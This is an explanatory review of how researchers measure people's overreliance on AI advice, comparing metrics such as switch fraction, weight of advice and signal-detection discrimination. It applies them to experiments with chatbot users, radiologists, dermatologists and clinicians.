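Behavioural measures do not depend on self-reports, but each misses something. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI system's answers and may then change their own. The AI is right on 80 questions and the person's first answers are right on 60. Both are right on 48 questions, only the AI on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on eight.

The person keeps every answer that the AI agrees with. Where they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer on 16 of the 32 questions where the AI is right and on 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. The person finishes with 73 correct answers.

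| Measure | Formula | In the example | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 75/100 = 75% | Whether the AI had any influence |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 19/44 = 43% | Whether the switches were right |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Final answers that match a wrong AI answer ÷ all wrong AI answers | 11/20 = 55% | Whether the person already had the wrong answer |
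| Rejection of correct advice | Final answers that differ from a correct AI answer ÷ all correct AI answers | 16/80 = 20% | How often the person needed the advice |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a correct AI answer ÷ questions where only the AI was right at first | 16/32 = 50% | Whether the person also switches to wrong answers |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ questions where only the person was right at first | 9/12 = 75% | Whether the person ever switches |

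*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the agreement rate, the switch fraction, and accuracy on the questions where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's. In the example, that accuracy is 25 out of 44, or 57 per cent. Switching to the AI's answer every time would have given 32 out of 44, or 73 per cent. This person accepted some wrong answers from the AI but would still have scored higher by following it more often.

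For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a person guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, then settles on 26,000 after an AI suggests 30,000, they have moved 60% of the way to the AI's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.6. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight is *h*²/(*h*² + *a*²), where *h* and *a* are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the AI's errors. This comes to 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, which makes 0.6 too high, and 0.8 when the AI's typical error is half the person's, which makes 0.6 too low.

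An average of 0.5 on this measure might mean that everyone moved halfway toward the AI's advice, or that half the group copied the AI and the other half ignored it. When the advice equals a person's first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance as a pair. Either one is easy to maximise alone. A person who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and a person who never switches scores the reverse.

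In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI system's verdict. Among those who saw no explanation of the verdict, people switched to the AI's answer in about 30 per cent of the disagreements where it was right (relative AI reliance). Where it was wrong, they kept their own answer in about 72 per cent (relative self-reliance) and switched in the other 28. These similar switching rates suggest that people resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted advice of any kind, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 per cent to mean that people could largely recognise wrong advice.

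Even together, the two measures can overstate how well people judge the AI's answers. Relative AI reliance is calculated from questions that a person first got wrong, and relative self-reliance from questions that the person first got right. If people feel surer when they are right, someone who switches to the AI's answer whenever they feel unsure would score fairly well on both measures without examining the AI's answers.

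### Why the first answer matters

The judge-advisor design, which researchers developed to study advice between people, centers on recording a first answer. The person, called the judge, answers a question, receives advice and may then revise the answer. In the example, the person's final answers matched 11 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, but the person had already given eight of those before seeing the AI's answers, so the AI changed only three. Without the first answers, an experimenter would have attributed all 11 to the AI's influence.

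Schemmer and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, therefore leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree. This removes coincidences, but it also means that the measures in the table would miss some effects of agreement. For example, when an AI system repeats a person's mistake, the person may become more confident in the wrong answer or drop a plan to check it.

Judge-advisor experiments ask people to answer a question before they see advice, which may also change how they respond to that advice. People who have given an answer may want to defend it, and those who have worked on a problem understand it better. Many chatbot users ask before they have formed a view. Reluctance to switch answers in these experiments is therefore poor evidence that people would resist a wrong answer to a question they had not tried.

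Some people would change their answers on a second attempt even without advice. A control group that answers twice without advice shows how common this is.

Peters and Scharlau collected participants' unaided answers one to ten days before the session with the AI. The gap made participants less likely to feel bound by their first answers, but it also left more time for their answers to change through practice, forgetting or chance. Other researchers compare a group that has an AI system with one that does not. This shows how much the AI changed answers on average, but not whose answers it changed.

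Some experiments never ask people to answer without the AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions by whether the person followed the AI and whether the AI was right. Following correct advice counts as "correct adherence", even if the person already knew the answer.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

People may accept many wrong answers because they cannot tell them from correct ones, or because they demand little evidence before accepting any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two causes. In this theory, each AI answer seems more or less sound to the user. Correct answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some correct ones. The user accepts every answer that seems sound enough to exceed some threshold.

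Discrimination, written *d'*, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written *c*, is the user's cut-off, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A negative *c* means that the user leans towards accepting. If *H* is the share of correct answers that the user accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones,

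*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases. User A accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, while user B accepts 70 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. A appears to overtrust the system twice as much as B if we count only the wrong answers each user accepts.

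| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d'* | *c* | Errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 20 |
| User B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 30 |
| User A with the best threshold | 97% | 80% | 1.03 | −1.35 | 18.5 |

A and B are almost equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but A's threshold for accepting an answer leads to fewer errors. A accepts 12 wrong answers and rejects 8 correct ones, while B accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 24 correct ones.

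If both kinds of error are equally bad, A should accept even more answers. Before the user reads an answer, the odds that it is correct are four to one. An impression three times as typical of wrong answers as of correct ones still leaves the odds at four to three that the answer is correct. The user should reject an answer only if the impression it gives is more than four times as typical of wrong answers as of correct ones. In this model, an impression at the threshold is e^(*c* × *d'*) times as typical of correct answers as of wrong ones. The best threshold is where e^(*c* × *d'*) equals one quarter, so *c* = ln(0.25)/1.03, or about −1.35.

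At that threshold, A would accept about 80 per cent of wrong answers and make fewer errors than before. A high acceptance rate therefore does not by itself prove bias. A's actual threshold is stricter than the best one, so by this standard A is slightly too sceptical.

Under the expected-payoff standard, an experimenter would have to know how harmful each kind of error is before calling either A or B biased. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold is ln(*k*/4)/*d'*. A's threshold is best when *k* is about 1.8, and B's is best when *k* is 4.

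*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people whose job is to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. If a "hit" means catching an error instead of accepting a correct answer, the sign of *c* reverses, and A's becomes +0.77. Readers comparing thresholds from different papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used this method on ten datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and false news detection, with more than 41,000 decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. In every 100 cases, people disagreed with the AI about 21 times when it was right and 13 times when it was wrong. They ended up with the correct answer in about 17 or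 18 of these 34 cases, but would have been correct in 21 if they had always adopted the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also too reluctant to take advice.

The method also shows whether an apparent improvement reflects a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study detected no difference between the explanations' effect on people's willingness to follow right advice and their effect on willingness to follow wrong advice. When an AI is usually right, people can score higher just by following it more often.

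In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people were more inclined to accept automated advice when they had more information about the automation (response bias, *c*, fell from −0.30 to −0.48), but their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice did not change detectably. A researcher who looked only at correct advice would have counted the greater acceptance as a success.

The formulas of signal detection theory assume that impressions of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out, and the count of errors assumes that rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one. The second assumption holds for yes-or-no questions, but a person who rejects a chatbot's wrong account of a tax rule may not have a correct one to replace it. Guo and colleagues divide a person's shortfall into reliance loss and discrimination loss for a similar purpose, but measure it in lost payoff instead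 of standard deviations.

### Competing views of appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree on which behaviour counts as a failure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and found three views of what it is.

Ten studies took the traditional view, on which reliance is appropriate if the person's final decision follows correct advice or departs from wrong advice. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, whose view takes account of the first answer and covers only disagreements. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which is about whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms their decisions. The same sequence of answers can have a different name under each view:

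| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

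On the dominance view, a person who corrects a mistake by following good advice shows "beneficial overreliance", a term that would be contradictory on the traditional view.

The percentages differ as well. In the example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person's final answers matched 11 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so overreliance is 55 per cent under the traditional view. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 12 questions on which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. The person switched on three of them, or 25 per cent. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those three switches by all 44 disagreements, which gives 7 per cent. A reader who compares overreliance rates from different studies without checking the denominators could wrongly conclude that people behaved differently.

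The evidence in the review is also narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly workers recruited online, and in nearly half the studies the task had little to do with the participants' expertise. Novices are often poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the worse a person is at this, the more sensible it is to rely on either their own judgement or the AI's, whichever is usually right. Their acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to how a radiologist would treat advice on a scan. Professionals may catch more errors, but they may also reject more correct advice because they are confident in their own judgement.

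Seven studies used a simulated AI whose answers the experimenters chose, which let them control which answers were wrong. But a real system's errors tend to have causes, such as a blurred image or an ambiguous question, and an observant user could learn to expect errors in those cases. If the experimenters place errors at random, participants have no such pattern to learn, and they may seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would be with a real system.

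### Open-ended answers and questions without a correct one

Most of these measures suit an AI that gives a single answer and a person who adopts or rejects it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that they fail with chatbots. A user may accept one paragraph of a reply and reject the next, or keep a chatbot's outline and replace its facts. In a long conversation, the user's "first answer" may already reflect what the chatbot wrote earlier.

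Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, for example by counting the edits between the two. They also suggest recording whether users click on sources. But keeping the text unchanged doesn't necessarily indicate overtrust, since a user may have checked every sentence and found no reason to change any. Click data is also limited, because a user may open a source without reading it.

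Records from everyday use are more realistic but less complete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines real chatbot conversations and notes that such logs show what users write next but seldom what they believe or later decide. A user who stops replying may have accepted the answer, rejected it or gone to check it elsewhere.

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for cases of overreliance in a public database of 1,339 AI incidents, using three language models to classify the incidents. Such a database can show that harm occurs but not how often, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and doesn't count the times people relied on AI without trouble.

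Overtrust is harder to measure when people seek advice on questions that may have no correct answer, such as whether to leave a partner. One solution is to measure only how much the advice influences them. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* compared the choices of people who had received advice from ChatGPT with those of people who had not. One task was the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. A difference between the groups suggests that the advice had an effect, but the comparison is imperfect because the group without advice answered the questions alongside several other questionnaires.

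People can be influenced by AI advice without overrelying on it, because the advice may have contained a good argument. A stronger test is to give different people contradictory advice. If a chatbot tells some people to divert the trolley and others to leave it alone, the two recommendations cannot both be correct. People who follow whichever one they receive are influenced by something other than its correctness, and an experimenter can establish this without knowing which recommendation is right.

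*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies which AI adviser people choose for personal and moral advice when the advisers differ in how closely their decisions and reasons match the person's own. This shows what attracts people to an adviser, but preferring a like-minded one is not necessarily a mistake.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people over-rely when they follow the AI and do not get the outcome they wanted, which researchers might need to measure days or weeks later. This definition can be used where there is no answer key, but it has the same weakness as the outcome standard. Someone who takes sound career advice and then loses the new job in a recession would count as over-relying.

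When the correct answer takes years to emerge, researchers can use old cases. In one experiment in Berger and colleagues' collection, people predicted whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested, and their predictions could be checked against existing records of the three years after release. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, because police do not arrest everyone who commits another crime.

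### Artificial error rates

Experimenters need wrong answers to study how people respond to them, but a good AI system produces few. A system that is right 98 per cent of the time makes, on average, 0.32 errors in a 16-question test and four in a 200-question test. Most experimenters cannot keep participants for 200 questions, so they often plant errors or select questions that the system gets wrong.

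Schemmer and colleagues' experiment used a system that classified hotel reviews with 86 per cent accuracy. The researchers chose eight reviews that it had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified, so it was right on half of the reviews participants saw. They did not tell participants how accurate it was.

The AI's accuracy affects whether people should keep their own answers when it disagrees with them. Participants working alone were right about 55 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI was right in about 45 per cent of disagreements during the experiment, so people lost no accuracy on average by keeping their own answers. At the system's true accuracy of 86 per cent, it would have been right in about 83 per cent of disagreements, and keeping their own answers would have been a serious mistake.

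Users A and B show the effect on a measure of bias. The table assumes that each user's rates of accepting correct and wrong answers stay the same however reliable the AI is, and that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one.

| AI's reliability | A's errors in 100 cases | B's errors in 100 cases | Wrong answers A would accept with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 30 | 30% |
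| 80% | 20 | 30 | 80% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 30 | 99% |

In an experiment with an AI that is right half the time, A accepts twice as many wrong answers as the ideal user and does worse than B. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, A does far better than B and is, if anything, too cautious. An experimenter who tested only the first system might conclude that someone is biased when their habits suit the systems they normally use.

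Frequent errors may also distort the results. If people notice a run of mistakes, they may grow suspicious, and the experiment will underestimate how many wrong answers they would accept from a system that seldom fails. If they don't notice, they may keep accepting answers as readily as they would from a more accurate system, and the experiment will exaggerate the harm. Planted errors can also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. An absurd date in a history answer is easier to catch than a plausible reference to a court case that never took place, so the two errors test different things.

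The share of wrong answers that people accept can also sound more alarming than the number of mistakes that result. If people accept 60 per cent of wrong answers, a system that is wrong 20 per cent of the time leads to 12 accepted errors in every 100 answers. A system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time leads to 1.2, if people accept its errors at the same rate. To test whether they do, experimenters would have to vary the error rate and tell some participants what it is. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, should carry over from the laboratory better than the acceptance threshold, because it depends on how recognisable the errors are and not directly on how many there are.

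## How often do people accept wrong AI answers?

In published experiments, people have accepted from one in seven to four in five of the wrong answers an AI system gave them. Some of that range reflects real differences between chatbot users, nurses and medical specialists. The rest arises because researchers have divided the number of accepted errors by different totals.

### Aircraft, mammograms and drones

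The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a simple program that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) reported that half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid. Those without it did better, even though the aid was very reliable. That result depends partly on how many failures the experimenters included, because in Skitka's NASA report the students with an aid did modestly better than the others on all the events it handled correctly.

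Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a supposed AI system and asked them to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

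According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they did not compare these results with reading without AI, so the figures do not measure a fall from the radiologists' normal accuracy. If very experienced radiologists would have got 65 per cent right alone, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points and the correct ones raised it by 17.

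In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme in Britain, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also examined these images slightly less, at 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47.

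The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers gave the all-clear 39 per cent of the time with the tool and 21 per cent without it. This may be because the tool marked every region that scored at least ten out of 100 for suspicion, so a low score could reassure readers about an area that already worried them. On one normal mammogram where the AI's highest score was 35, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm alone and two did so with the AI. Every reader worked alone first, so practice could also explain part of the change in both directions, as could chance.

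The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, far too many for a screening programme. When an AI misses fewer cancers, readers can rely on it in the same way and still find more cancers overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. The trial measured the overall benefit of reading with AI, unlike the reader experiments, which measured the harm when the AI was wrong.

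*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless by design. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to launch a simulated missile.

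When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. Participants hardly ever changed an answer the robot agreed with, so the reversals were not just spontaneous changes of mind.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. They argue that participants could have inferred that something was wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time, particularly since it had introduced itself as fallible. But participants rated their confidence in their own first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Someone guessing between two options would disagree with a perfect robot half the time too, so an unsure participant could learn very little from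 the disagreements. Participants also did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Those in the second experiment wrongly rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and given that belief, it was reasonable to defer to it.

### A chatbot that people could ignore

These experiments gave participants advice whether or not they wanted it, whereas chatbot users have to ask for it. In their puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave let participants choose whether to ask. Across three of the puzzle experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions each, and the combined analysis covered 9,593 answers. For most questions, participants could consult ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) in a window inside the survey, and chance determined whether its answer to each one was correct or faulty.

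In the first experiment, the 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. The 238 people with one got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. Both averages include the questions on which participants never opened the chatbot, nearly half of the total. Participants with access were more confident in their answers, and those who reported more trust in AI followed more of the chatbot's faulty answers.

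Accounts of this research say sometimes that people accepted 73 per cent of the faulty answers and sometimes that they accepted about 80 per cent. Both figures are in the paper:

- **79.8 per cent** is from the first experiment alone. It is the share of faulty answers that participants adopted on questions where they consulted the chatbot.
- **73.2 per cent** is the same share pooled across all the studies, including the groups that worked against a clock or received payment and feedback. On another 19.7 per cent of these questions, participants rejected the faulty answer and got the question right. On the remaining 7.1 per cent, they rejected it and gave a different wrong answer.

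Both figures cover only the questions on which participants opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, they opened it on 52.8 per cent of the questions with a faulty chatbot and adopted its wrong answer on 79.8 per cent of those. They therefore gave the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42 per cent of all the questions with a faulty chatbot.

The acceptance rates also overstate how many errors the chatbot caused. Its faulty answers were the intuitive mistakes that the puzzles are designed to provoke, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. Many participants counted as accepting a faulty answer would therefore have made a mistake anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they consulted the chatbot, but the control group allows an estimate. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall. If the chatbot had an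 effect only on questions where people opened it, it lowered accuracy on those questions by about 27 points. By the same calculation, an accurate chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points on the questions where people opened it.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per question and the rest unlimited time. The time limit lowered accuracy from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent on questions with the chatbot available, and from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on the one question each participant answered without it.

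Participants opened the chatbot on 49.9 per cent of questions under time pressure and 53.9 per cent without, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on it. When participants opened it, they followed 72.3 per cent of its faulty answers under time pressure and 74.6 per cent without. Time pressure mainly reduced their ability to replace a wrong answer with a right one. In the pooled analysis, correct rejections of faulty answers fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2 per cent, while rejections that led to another wrong answer rose by about eight points to 13.8 per cent. Part of this may be due to scoring, since Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong.

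Under a time limit, people still did better with an accurate chatbot than without one. Participants who opened the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3 per cent when it was accurate and 12.1 per cent when it was faulty, compared with 34.0 per cent for those who opened it once or never.

The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, tested payment and feedback together. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the accurate AI answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent.

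A signal detection analysis of these group percentages suggests that paid participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly less willing to accept answers in general. Discrimination (*d'*) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the acceptance threshold (*c*) moved only from −1.0 to −0.8. This is probably because paid participants solved more of the puzzles themselves, as their accuracy on the question without a chatbot was 64.2 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent in the control group.

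Paid participants got 45.5 per cent of questions right with a faulty chatbot, compared with 30.7 per cent for the control group. But because they also scored higher unaided, their accuracy fell further, by 18.7 percentage points against 11.7 for the control group. With accurate and faulty chatbot answers combined, paid participants scored 63.3 per cent, no better than they did alone, while the control group gained about seven points. Each person answered only one unaided question, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a chatbot that is wrong half the time is of little use to people who are already trying hard.

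The experiment always paired payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Even with both, participants adopted about 58 per cent of the faulty answers they looked at.

### Clinicians who accepted half of the errors

Professionals working in their own field might do better than people solving unfamiliar, low-stakes puzzles. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online survey panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

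Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50 per cent) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16 per cent). In these totals, the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, all from a group that had 45 seconds per case. Without those decisions, participants accepted 52 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13 per cent of the correct ones.

The clinicians accepted the AI's recommendations too readily, given that it was wrong slightly more often than right and that both kinds of mistake carried a ten-point penalty. Their acceptance rates correspond to a *d'* of about 1.0 and a threshold of −0.5, when the best threshold would have been about 0.1. They made the right decision in 66 per cent of cases, and using the best threshold with the same ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones would have raised this only to about 69 per cent. Nearly all the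 remaining mistakes came from difficulty in telling the two apart.

Before they received feedback, participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower for trust than correct ones, on a seven-point scale. On average, then, they found the errors less convincing but still accepted half of them. Choudhury and colleagues caution that these averages do not show that any individual recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

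The study was a small pilot, and nobody independently checked the participants' credentials. The researchers also did not record participants' answers before they saw the AI's, so the 50 per cent may include errors they would have made without it.

### Physicians who trusted a label over results

In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so physicians could find out from the outcomes alone that the AI system's labels were wrong.

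In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients given the drug recovered, compared with 20 per cent of those not given it. The physicians treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

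When physicians acted on the AI's label, they produced misleading evidence for it. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because fewer of the others received an effective drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would think the AI had been right. To see the mistake, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only.

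The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used an ineffective drug. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether they received it or not, so the total recoveries no longer favoured either label. The physicians still treated 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. They may have been counting the patients who took the drug and recovered, about 16 in the first group and eight in the second. The AI label can account for the 20-point gap between the ratings, but the whole overestimate cannot be attributed to it, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no group of physicians without labels.

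Vinas and colleagues accept that this behaviour could be sensible deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reason not to. This is a good defence of the early treatment decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings, because by then each physician had seen the outcomes of 60 patients and was asked about those outcomes. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more, which also suggests that reliance does not always come from trust.

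### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found nearly the reverse. In their study, 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They gave a rating, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80 per cent accurate, which matched the test, where it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

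When a dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14 per cent). When the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist corrected the mistake in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10 per cent). The dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 64 to 65 per cent. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right on 79 per cent of the images. They ignored nearly all of the AI's advice, which prevented most of the mistakes it could have caused but left far more of their own mistakes uncorrected.

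Sánchez describes a similar loss in a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, physicians without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. Physicians with access missed most of the possible improvement, though some may have asked the model poor questions rather than rejected good answers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* reports an earlier experiment on melanoma images in which dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 46 per cent of the time, more than four times the rate that Küper and colleagues found. Dermatologists judged images of skin lesions in both experiments, so neither the profession nor the type of task can explain the gap.

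### Why the results differ

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with the dermatologists' low reliance and suggest that specialist knowledge and the type of task may explain the difference. But the two figures, 50 per cent and 14 per cent, measure different things. The 14 per cent excludes 546 of the 1,115 cases with wrong AI advice, because in those the dermatologist was already wrong before seeing the advice. If these cases are included, as they are in the clinician pilot, the dermatologists ended with a wrong answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases, or 56 per cent.

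| Study | Participants | AI errors in the test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 238 people with a chatbot | About half | Faulty answers adopted, out of those consulted | 80% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people | Random advice | Answers reversed, out of all disagreements | 58% and 67% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 clinicians, mostly nurses | 11 of 21 | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of all wrong ones | 50% |
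| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Correct first answers lost, out of those that met wrong advice | 14% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Wrong final answers, out of all cases with wrong advice | 56% |

The 56 per cent is not perfectly comparable with the clinicians' 50 per cent, because Küper and colleagues counted undecided answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. Still, it removes most of the reason to think that dermatologists gave fewer wrong answers than nurses after wrong advice. There is still evidence that the AI caused few of the dermatologists' mistakes, but nobody knows how many of the nurses' mistakes it caused.

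The dermatologists may also have kept their answers because they had already committed to them. But commitment alone cannot be enough, since Holbrook and colleagues also recorded first answers and found that participants reversed most of them when the robot disagreed. Those participants were very unsure of what they had seen, and the ones who changed their answers had started out less confident than the ones who didn't. Committing to a first answer probably helps people resist wrong advice mainly when they have good reason to believe that answer.

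The evidence on expertise fits this explanation. When Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions, the very experienced ones did much better than the inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for scans where the AI wrongly marked a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without the AI but only seven of 30 with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience also relied on the AI less. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, the disease was invented, so physicians could not use their medical training to check the AI's labels. They made the same mistakes as members of the public had made in an earlier version.

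This kind of expertise has to concern the case at hand. Knowing about AI may not be a substitute, since Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Expertise also does not always improve decisions, because the experienced dermatologists who resisted wrong advice also rejected more of the correct advice.

The AI's error rate does not easily explain the contrast. The clinicians' system was wrong more than half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for the dermatologists' system, and the clinicians received feedback after every case. They had more reason to be suspicious, yet they accepted most of the system's recommendations. The order of the errors may have contributed, because the first four recommendations were all correct. Dratsch and colleagues similarly began with ten correct suggestions. Early good advice could create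 trust that fades slowly after later errors. However, the clinicians' trust ratings fell over the session in only one of the two sets of cases, and the researchers did not vary the order of errors independently of the cases, so their data cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

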